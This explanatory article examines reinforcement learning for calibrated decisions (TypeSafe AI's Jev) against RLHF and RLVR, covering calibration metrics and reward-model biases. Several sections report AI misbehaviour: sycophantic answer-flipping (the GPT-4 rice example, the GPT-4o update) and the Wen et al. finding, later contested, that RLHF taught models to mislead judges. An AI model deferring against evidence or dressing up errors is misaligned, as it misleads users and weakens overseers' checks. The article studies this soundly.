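# Reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions: can it align models with truth instead of human preference ratings?

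## What do preference ratings, outcomes and calibration mean here?

Reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD) is a method for training AI models to give probabilities that match how often their answers are right. The name comes from the company TypeSafe AI, which used the unpublished method to train Jev, a model it announced on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Developers usually train chatbots by rewarding answers that people rate highly, but people sometimes give high ratings to wrong answers. Basing the reward on what turns out to be correct might avoid this problem, which is partly why such methods attract interest.

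### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, and at that stage it does little more than continue whatever passage it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The model completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. This further training is called post-training.

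Post-training usually starts with the model learning to imitate example answers that people or other models wrote. Reinforcement learning comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, and rate them. They then use the ratings as the reward, adjusting the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

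During this loop, the model gets a single number for its whole response, with no explanation and no correct answer to copy. If a response was both correct and flattering, the adjustment can make both qualities more likely, because a single number cannot separate them. What the model learns therefore depends almost entirely on where the number comes from.

In commercial models, the training signal comes from several sources. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The company weights these signals against one another. So when people contrast "training on ratings" with "training on truth", they are usually describing separate signals, and a finished chatbot may have been trained on both.

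### Where the reward comes from

The best-known source of reward is human comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its familiar form for chatbots. The team, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt from best to worst, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team used the reward model's prediction as the reward.

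That last step ran on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. People are too slow and too expensive to rate every response that reinforcement learning generates, so the reward in RLHF is a forecast of a human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

Training on preferences is still useful because many requests, such as one for a short story about a bear at the beach, have no correct answer to check against. Question answering made up only about 15 per cent of the prompts used to train the reward model on contractors' rankings. Most of the rest were requests to write, rewrite, brainstorm or chat.

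When an answer key exists, a program can do the scoring. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that rewards the model only if a check confirms that its answer is correct. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and tests code by running it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, notes that flattery has no effect on such a program, provided that the check captures what the developer wants. The method only works on tasks that somebody can check.

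The usual RLVR reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a carefully derived answer, and that declining to answer gets the same 0 as a wrong answer. Under this reward, a model never scores lower by guessing than by declining to answer, and it scores higher if the guess is right.

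With a calibration reward, the model also gives a probability that its answer is right, and the reward depends on how well that probability fits the outcome. A confident wrong answer gets a low reward. A correct answer with a needlessly low probability also loses some reward, as MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* explains in its account of the work by Damani and colleagues. The reward is normally calculated with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they report their true beliefs.

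RLVR and calibration rewards can use the same answer key, but they use it differently. The answer key consists of outcome labels, which record what was correct or what happened. These labels can come from a program, but a court ruling, a lab result or next month's sales figure would also work. A developer could even use raters' choices as the labels and train a model to give well-calibrated probabilities of what raters will pick. "Calibrated" describes how well probabilities match the labels, whether or not the labels are true.

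### Calibration and how to measure it

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of calibration. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be right, and accuracy should match confidence at every other level too. A model that reports 95 per cent confidence but is right half the time is badly miscalibrated, and a user who relies on that number has no cue to seek a second opinion.

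With a finite set of questions nobody can test every possible confidence level, so researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with these invented results:

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
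| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The model's 50 per cent means 50 per cent. Its 90 per cent means 70. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = (20/100 × 0) + (30/100 × 0.10) + (50/100 × 0.20) = 0.13

On average, then, the stated confidence is 13 percentage points away from the accuracy. Zero would be perfect.

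Such figures aren't always comparable between papers, because papers calculate them differently. Damani and colleagues sort answers into ten groups and average the gaps without squaring them, as Guo and colleagues do. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, describe squaring each gap before averaging. For the table above, that would give 0.023 instead of 0.13 for the same model.

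A model can also have a low ECE when its probabilities don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If a second model also gets 63 of the same 100 questions right and reports 63 per cent confidence on every one, its ECE is zero. But its probabilities are useless for deciding which answers to check, because they are all the same. Tian and colleagues note the extreme case, in which a system that guesses at random on two-option questions and always reports 50 per cent confidence has a perfect ECE. For this reason, researchers often report the Brier score as well. It is the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, so it also depends on whether the model gives its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

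Whether a model counts as "calibrated" also depends on how its confidence is measured and which questions it is tested on. A chatbot can state its confidence in words or digits, or a researcher can estimate it from how often the model produces a given answer. Tian and colleagues treat these as separate measurements because they can disagree within one model. Guo and colleagues define calibration over a particular distribution of questions and answers, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia could be badly calibrated on contract law. A model that is well calibrated on plain questions could also be badly calibrated on questions that include somebody's opinion.

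### Sycophancy and preference-driven error

That last possibility is close to what researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation in which a user asks GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020. GPT-4 correctly answers China. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then apologises and changes its answer to India, although the user has given no evidence or alternative answer.

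Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. That fits the example, but it assumes a motive that is hard to observe and doesn't specify what counts as unwanted. More recent work ties the term to evidence. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, stress that agreeing with a user who is right is good service. The failure they measure is agreement when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, describe factual sycophancy as giving a user's assertion more weight than its support justifies. If the user in the rice conversation had pasted in a table of national harvests, the model would have been right to shift somewhat toward the user's view, even if the table later proved wrong. By the same standard,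 a model that accepts an unsupported assertion has shifted too far, even if the assertion is true.

Sycophancy here means shifting an answer further towards what the user believes or wants to hear than the evidence warrants. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) excludes mistakes that a model would make even if the user gave no opinion, because those show a lack of competence. The natural test is to ask the same question with and without the user's view and compare the answers.

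The word "sycophancy" also has a wider use. When OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it said the model had flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Much of this behaviour has no outcome label. A calibration reward can act directly only on cases of sycophancy where somebody can eventually establish who was right.

A preference-driven error is one that a model makes because the people whose ratings trained it preferred the wrong answer, possibly without knowing it was wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a gap between what is correct and what looks correct to humans. In the paper's programming task, each problem came with 34 tests on average, and a correct program had to pass all of them. The human judges had ten minutes and mostly relied on simple tests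 of their own, about 2.4 per program in a pilot study. A program that handles small inputs but fails on large ones can look correct to such a judge. If judgements like that set the reward, training makes such programs more common.

No user in the programming case expressed an opinion, so the error is preference-driven but not sycophantic. Sycophancy can also occur without preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models defer to a claim in the prompt before they have had any such training. A model's deference to a user therefore doesn't prove that it learned to defer from ratings. Establishing the cause requires comparing versions of the model that differ in their training.

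### The reward question and the behaviour question

Whether calibration training can align models with truth instead of ratings is really two questions, and they need different evidence.

The reward question is whether a model would collect the most reward by giving true answers and accurate probabilities. Wen and colleagues distinguish actual correctness, the ratings that hurried humans give, and the automatic stand-in for those ratings that training uses. RLHF trains a model to score well on the stand-in, which has the same weaknesses as the ratings. A reward that uses outcome labels replaces both the ratings and the stand-in, so it depends on the labels instead. If the labels are sound, algebra can answer much of the reward question. The same algebra holds when the labels contain mistakes or record what raters liked, but the model then learns to match the wrong thing. An outsider cannot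 do this analysis for Jev without knowing the reward formula and the labels.

The behaviour question is whether a model trained on such a reward sticks to the evidence when a user argues against it. Reinforcement learning scores only the responses a model gives during training. If every training prompt is a bare exam question, even a flawless reward doesn't depend on how the model responds when a user objects. That behaviour has to carry over from the original training text, the imitation stage, or a round of RLHF.

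Better calibration might even make a model's answers less steady in some cases. Yao and colleagues point out that a user's suggestion flips an answer only when its pull is at least as large as the model's initial lead for its own answer over the suggested one. Suppose a model gives its answer 95 per cent and the main alternative 5, and calibration training shrinks that lead by bringing the figures to a more accurate 65 and 35. If the pull of a user's opinion stays the same, the model will now change its answer more easily. To prevent this, training would also have to reduce the pull, which it could do if the training prompts included user opinions of varying reliability.

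Counting flips alone would not settle the behaviour question either, since a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score even if it ignored every good correction. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad ask for evaluations that measure both how much a model's answer changes when a user merely asserts something and whether it still changes when someone gives a good reason.

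## What is reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, and who proposes it?

TypeSafe AI developed RLCD so that AI could make decisions inside ordinary software without human supervision. The company brings up sycophancy only when explaining why chatbots are hard to trust with such work. Diogo Almeida, the chief executive, founded TypeSafe in 2024 with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer.

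Almeida helped to build RLHF, which he criticises. At OpenAI he worked on GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on contractors' rankings. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) recalls thinking that chat models might lead to artificial general intelligence, then deciding that something big was missing. He asks why there wasn't more automation if models had been superhuman at chat for years.

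Almeida's launch post, dated 14 September, introduced a new model architecture, a way to produce all of a model's answers at once, and RLCD as the training method. Jev is the first public model to combine them. He writes that Jev performs about as well as existing language models on quick judgements and is around a hundred times faster and more efficient.

Researchers had already used the abbreviation RLCD in 2023 for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. This method prompts a model once to follow a principle and once to break it, then treats the first response as the preferred one. It is a variant of preference training and is unrelated to calibration.

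### What goes into Jev and what comes out

A developer sends Jev a "state", which can be any text or data record, along with one or more questions about it. In TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the opening page of its documentation, the company lists three types of question:

- A Choice question offers a list of options. Jev returns its pick, a probability for every option and a separate confidence figure.
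- A Score question offers a scale whose levels the developer describes. Jev returns a score, again with probabilities and a confidence figure.
- A Noul question offers a statement that may be true or false. Jev returns one number between 0 and 1. Noul is short for Bernoulli, as Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, explains, after the probability distribution for events with two possible outcomes.

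Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from outside the company, includes a real request from 21 September. The state was a support ticket from a customer whose third payout that week had bounced with an error code, and who had to pay two contractors by Friday. Jev answered four questions about it in 0.45 seconds:

| Question | Type | Jev's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this ticket? (billing, technical, account, sales) | Choice | billing | 0.97 |
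| Does the customer need a reply today? | Noul | yes | 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer? (Calm, Mildly annoyed, Frustrated, Angry) | Score | Frustrated | 0.66 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Noul | no | 0.93 |

For the frustration question, Jev also gave an expected level of 2.34. This is the average if Calm counts as 0, Angry counts as 3 and the remaining 34 per cent is on Angry: 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34. A program could use this number to put angrier customers first. It could also send any ticket with a team probability above 0.95 to that team and leave the rest for a person to sort.

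Almeida cares about calibration because of rules like that. He writes that a model that gets a task right 95 per cent of the time can't automate it if nothing identifies the other 5 per cent. A threshold of 0.95 keeps errors to the expected level only if the model is well calibrated.

TypeSafe AI advises developers to ask about things that a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds. This fits the name System One, since psychologists use "System 1" for fast, intuitive thinking. For harder problems, the company recommends splitting them into several small questions. To rate a start-up's pitch, for example, a developer would ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combine the scores with a formula.

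Willison prefers to call Jev a decision model. Almeida resists that label because he says the category can do more than make decisions. However, 龙 reports in *Jev创始人：“造产品、不造神* that Almeida readily called Jev a classifier on a podcast from the investment firm a16z.

### How the company contrasts RLHF, RLVR and RLCD

Almeida's launch post compares the three kinds of training by what they optimise for and where he thinks the resulting models are useful:

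| Training method | What it optimises for | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Writing and chat responses that human raters prefer | Chatbots, copilots and coding agents, with a person involved |
| RLVR | Outputs that a program can verify | Mathematical proofs, optimising low-level code |
| RLCD | Answers with "epistemically honest probabilities" on quick judgements | Classifying, routing, scoring and checking inside software |

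The rows describe pure methods, so a product such as ChatGPT, whose training mixes several signals, doesn't belong entirely in the first one.

At a conference talk before the launch, someone asked Almeida whether TypeSafe's approach was another form of RLVR. According to AI Engineer, he said it wasn't, because RLVR aims for verifiable correctness while TypeSafe aims for calibrated decision-making. The two approaches could still be closely related, since both can rely on the same known correct answers, but Almeida didn't explain in the talk whether TypeSafe uses such answers.

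### Almeida's case against RLHF

Almeida argues that a chatbot assists somebody who is present, so satisfying that person is part of its job, whereas software that runs unattended only has to get the task right. In its manifesto, *Composable AI*, TypeSafe AI argues that training AI to be a "pleasant assistant" predictably leads to AI that needs humans in the loop. On the a16z podcast, Almeida blamed the use of human judges to evaluate models. He said this makes the models look good, but the field has been optimising for the judges instead of for automation.

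In his talk, Almeida gave an example from social media in which someone sent ChatGPT an audio file of fart sound effects, presented it as their own music and asked for feedback. ChatGPT treated it as an eerie atmospheric piece. Almeida's explanation is that a model that lacks the answer can give whatever response is most likely to please. He also argues that a reward model can easily detect doubt and score it lower, which pushes the chatbot towards confident answers even when it has little information.

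A further argument, about the model's probabilities, appears in 虎嗅网's *对话Jev创始人* (2026), a Chinese version of a launch-week interview that the outlet (Huxiu in English) posted on 18 October. The host suggested that RLHF makes a model collapse towards the answer people most want to hear, rather than what the model is actually sure of. Almeida called this "mode dropping" and said almost nobody pays attention to this harm of RLHF.

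Mode dropping means that a model stops producing some of the plausible answers it used to produce. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question with A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time, and these shares match how often each answer is right. If raters prefer A, RLHF might push its share up to 99 per cent. The model would then give A a probability of 99 per cent, even though A is right only 60 per cent of the time.

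In this invented case, though, the model has become more accurate. It was right 52 per cent of the time when it mixed its answers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and it is now right about 60 per cent of the time. So mode dropping can ruin calibration without making answers less true. RLHF would make them less true only if raters preferred B, the answer that is more often wrong, and the claim that raters prefer such answers needs its own evidence.

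Almeida also thinks mode dropping helps models write text. He cites the AI scientist Yann LeCun's argument that the chance of a mistake should grow with the length of an answer. If each word had an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing an error, a 500-word answer would be free of errors less than 1 per cent of the time. Real chatbots do far better. Almeida thinks this is because they have dropped unusual continuations, which makes them conservative enough to write at length but distorts their probabilities. He concludes that a model built to write text is a poor tool for making decisions.

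He supports this mostly with analogies, especially with image generators that learn to produce only the most common kinds of picture. AI Engineer notes that he didn't derive the analogy formally, and that InstructGPT, which he worked on, hallucinated less than the GPT-3 model it started from. So RLHF doesn't always make a model hallucinate more, whatever it does to the model's probabilities.

### Refusals as type errors

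Almeida's objection to refusals also comes from thinking of the model as part of a program. A refusal then resembles a type error, which occurs when code receives a different kind of value than it was written to handle. A program that needs "billing" or "technical" can't use an apology. In the interview, he gives the example of a programmer who is debugging and is told that the model can't read a file named "DNA.py". He also worries that when a component deep inside a larger system refuses, the developers who depend on it may have no idea what went wrong.

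He accepts safety training in chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, but objects to building it into the layer that developers use. He distinguishes capability alignment, which makes a model do what its user wants, from safety alignment, which makes it follow constraints set by a third party. He thinks safety alignment often works against capability alignment.

Jev therefore always returns numbers, whereas a chatbot can write that it doesn't know. A developer can tell that a question is beyond Jev's ability only if the probabilities are spread out or the confidence figure is low, and would lose that warning if Jev were poorly calibrated.

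### Why Jev "can't" hallucinate

Almeida writes in the launch post that Jev "can't" hallucinate. That word usually means that a model presents something invented as fact, such as a court case that never took place. Jev writes no text, and the developer defines every possible answer in advance, so it can't make up a court case. For the support ticket, the answer to the first question could only be billing, technical, account or sales.

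That guarantee covers the form of the answer, not whether billing was the right team. The ticket contained an error code, and Jevals' request included error messages in its description of the technical team, so a reasonable person might have sent the ticket there. If the technical team was the correct choice, Jev was 97 per cent confident in a wrong answer.

A fixed list can force a wrong answer, because Jev spreads its probabilities over the options in a Choice question. If a lawyer's software lists four court cases and none supports the argument, one of the four will still get the highest probability unless the developer has added "none of these". A low confidence figure might reveal the problem, but that depends on how well Jev's training prepared it for lists with no right answer.

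Some questions have no right answer. Willison had Jev score each city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?", and Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto lowest. The scores had the correct type, but there was no fact for them to match. Jev also gives no reasons, so Willison couldn't see what had produced the ranking, and he warns that such scores could hide bias.

Developers can also build text from permitted answers. Willison describes jevchat, a program by Kyle Pena that repeatedly uses Jev to pick the next symbol in a reply. Every symbol comes from the allowed set, but the finished sentence can still be false.

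### From honest probabilities to truth

"Epistemically honest probabilities" is a claim about how well Jev's numbers reflect its uncertainty. Elsewhere in the launch post, Almeida explains "calibrated" more loosely, to mean that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. This is weaker than calibration in the standard sense, because a model that is right only 70 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence can still satisfy it, as long as its less confident answers are right less often.

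Almeida has been more modest about Jev in conversation. The editors at 虎嗅网 write that he admits its calibration and reliability still have clear room for improvement, and in the interview itself he says that Jev is a long way from being as predictable as a database query, which is what he wants. An outside test supports this. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) found that answers with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44 per cent of the time.

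Almeida doesn't say in the launch post or the talk that this kind of training aligns models with truth, which is a considerably stronger claim. He comes closest in the talk, where he contrasts looking right with being right and asks for systems that do the task correctly and stay calibrated about what they know. But he presents these as requirements for automation. On the a16z podcast, he described his ultimate goal as technology that does what its user means, which concerns intent more than truth.

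RLCD replaces human opinion with fact only if the outcomes that TypeSafe scores probabilities against are themselves facts rather than somebody's opinions. A reader could overlook this condition and draw the stronger thesis from his critique, reasoning that RLHF rewards answers that please people while RLCD rewards accurate probabilities.

### What TypeSafe has not disclosed

TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data, source of outcome labels or reward formula. When someone at the talk asked whether the model gets rewards throughout a process or only at the end, Almeida did not confirm either.

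He has said a little more about data. According to 虎嗅网, he avoids training directly on customers' requests because most of them come from a few common uses, and a model trained on them could become too specialised in what people ask for today. TypeSafe instead looks for gaps in the model's abilities and fills them with unusual cases. This partly explains how the company chooses its questions, but not how it decides which answers are right.

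In the support ticket example, a program can check whether a payout failed, but a person or another AI model has to judge whether the customer was frustrated or angry. If TypeSafe trained Jev on labels like that, a perfectly calibrated 0.66 for "Frustrated" would mean that the labeller would choose that label about two times in three. *What Is RLCD?* (Zhang, 2026), written from outside the company, reconstructs the method as an extension of the reward models used in RLHF. If that reconstruction is right, human preferences may be even more central to the method.

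## Why can training on human ratings reward wrong answers?

In RLHF, facts affect the reward only through the choices of human raters. If raters choose a wrong answer more often than the right one, the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Training can then make the model give that answer much more often than the raters' choices alone would suggest.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Raters usually compare answers instead of giving each one a mark, so developers need a way to turn choices into numbers. They commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

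P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent.

The reward model learns these scores from the raters' choices. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

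A reward model has a high loss if it gives low probabilities to the choices that raters actually made.

Suppose a user asks a question and mentions a mistaken belief about the answer. One response agrees with the user and is wrong, while another corrects the user and is right. Raters pick the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time. The loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 60 per cent, which requires this gap between the two rewards:

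r(wrong) − r(right) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

Asking more raters of the same kind would only make this estimate more precise. The reward model also gets no information about why raters chose a wrong answer. They may have believed it or just liked its tone.

### Turning the reward into a changed model

The developer now trains the chatbot to earn more reward. With no restraint, this would push it towards whatever scores highest, including strange text that happens to exploit a flaw in the reward model. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

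average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref stands for the starting model's probabilities and π for the trained model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective has an exact formula:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

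Suppose the starting model gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e^0.405 = 1.5, from 30:70 to 45:70, so the model ends up wrong 39 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58, and the model ends up wrong 96 per cent of the time.

| β | Factor | Wrong answers if 60% of raters prefer the wrong one | Wrong answers if 60% prefer the right one |
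|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 96% | 0.7% |

Although the raters were almost evenly split, the model gives the wrong answer nearly every time when the penalty is weak. With β = 0.1, even a 51 per cent preference for the wrong answer would lead the model to give it 39 per cent of the time. The last column shows that the same process can remove errors just as efficiently, so whether RLHF makes a model more or less truthful on a question depends on which answer its raters prefer.

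### When agreement becomes more common

Real questions have many possible responses, some that agree with the user and some that correct them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes agreement more common overall. If a strong penalty lets the model change only a little, agreement increases when agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the penalty is weak, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the average.

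Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeing responses. Nine of these read well, and each beats the correction 60 per cent of the time. The tenth is so gushing that it wins only 1 per cent of the time, which pulls the average reward of the agreeing responses slightly below the correction's. Yet if the model starts out agreeing 30 per cent of the time, spread evenly over the ten responses, training with β = 1 raises that to about 37 per cent, because it makes the gushing response very rare and the other nine more common. A developer who checked only the average reward would have expected less agreement.

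The effect also depends on how often the starting model gives the wrong answer. If it never does, multiplying that share leaves it at zero, and Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears when a model is confident in its knowledge. But even a small share can grow. With the 60 per cent preference and β = 0.1, a wrong answer that starts at 1 per cent of responses ends at 37 per cent.

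To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the team added a user's mistaken suggestion or unsupported challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and the team scored them all with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the error had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

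They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, and it also means these reward models favoured correction on most prompts. But the formulas assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so they predict the direction of change better than its size.

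### What raters actually choose

Sharma and colleagues looked for a bias towards agreeing with the user in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of response comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer a response.

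In the worked example with β = 0.1, a 56 per cent preference for the wrong answer, just six points above an even split, would raise that answer's probability from 30 to 83 per cent. But a response that endorses a user's mistake gains from agreeing with the user and loses from being untrue, so which response raters would choose can't be determined from the feature estimates alone.

Sharma and colleagues tested this comparison on 266 misconceptions, using the reward model from the training of Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot. The reward model scored a response that persuasively agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less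 reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers deliberately made the test tough by not letting crowdworkers look anything up and by choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each agreeing response.

Those results date from 2023. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, re-examined HH-RLHF along with two other collections. To separate warranted agreement from sycophancy, they had an AI grader assess both the user's claim and how far each response agreed with it. Their measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The table gives this gap in percentage points:

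| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users comparing two models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, which weakens the case that raters reward flattery. Chatbot Arena's users were the exception, favouring agreement most on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Such claims rarely have the outcome labels that a calibration reward needs.

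Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the data are right, a model may learn that agreement itself earns reward, and then agree with users who are wrong.

### Would better raters help?

The differences between collections suggest that they would. In Chatbot Arena, people judge responses to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes rewards favor sycophancy more, because someone with a misconception tends to prefer a response that shares it. An independent rater may not have the same misconception. The table is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't test it, because the collections also differ in their questions and instructions.

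Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters. They also suggest checking how often the agreeing answer is preferred for each type of claim and rebalancing the data before training. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining several people's judgements or giving raters assistance. These measures would keep RLHF but make the raters' choices match the truth more closely.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge isn't necessarily safer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores, using instructions that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising them led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The team had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

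### Rewards for sounding confident

Some errors arise when the reward model generalises from the raters' choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that both favoured agreeable answers to a similar degree, but the reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did. Better raters would help with the bias towards agreeable answers, but fixing the other two also requires a better reward model.

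Reward models can also score a confident response above a better one. Leng and colleagues tested a public reward model, ArmoRM, on pairs of responses from a benchmark for reward models, in which one response is known to be better. ArmoRM gave the better response the higher score 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a confidence level out of 10 to each response. When the better response stated 0 to 3 and the worse one 7 to 10, ArmoRM's success rate fell to 41 per cent.

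They also compared copies of the same response that differed only in stated confidence. Among the better responses, the high-confidence copy won 2,884 times and lost 89 times. Among the worse responses, it won 2,598 times and lost 374 times. Tulu 2 DPO, a chatbot that can also serve as a reward model, had a milder form of the same bias, with high confidence winning about 60 per cent of the time.

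ArmoRM rewarded confidence in good answers, which makes sense, but also in bad ones. Leng and colleagues also found that two chatbots reported a narrower range of confidence after preference training, mostly near the top of the scale. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

These results support Almeida's claim that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. They don't show that RLHF must have this bias, because both papers also reduced it. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained with the new rewards had an ECE 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than with ordinary RLHF. The method needed no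 answer key, but without one it taught the model to be confident in whatever raters preferred.

### Do models learn to make errors more convincing?

More seriously, RLHF might teach models to hide their mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested this with their programming task and with questions about long passages, giving judges three minutes to assess the answer to each question. After RLHF, the judges' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs.

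Much of this evidence now looks unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). According to their full write-up, the bugs prevented the model from learning to be right, so it unsurprisingly learned to be persuasive. When they repeated one version of the reading experiment with the bugs fixed and a newer Llama model, the result reversed, and RLHF appeared to greatly improve the model's accuracy.

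They didn't repeat the programming experiment, in which the code had truncated about 35 per cent of the prompts. In a forum version of the post, they say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive follows from the formulas whenever a persuasive error wins more comparisons than a correct answer. But their repeat suggests that when a model can find the right answer, giving it may be the easiest way to win approval.

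### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A commercial example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI says added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began releasing the update on 24 April, saw by the 27th that the model was behaving badly, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

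Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users had tried it, and their feedback and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. A bias towards agreeable answers could therefore affect both the training and the check that should have caught the problem.

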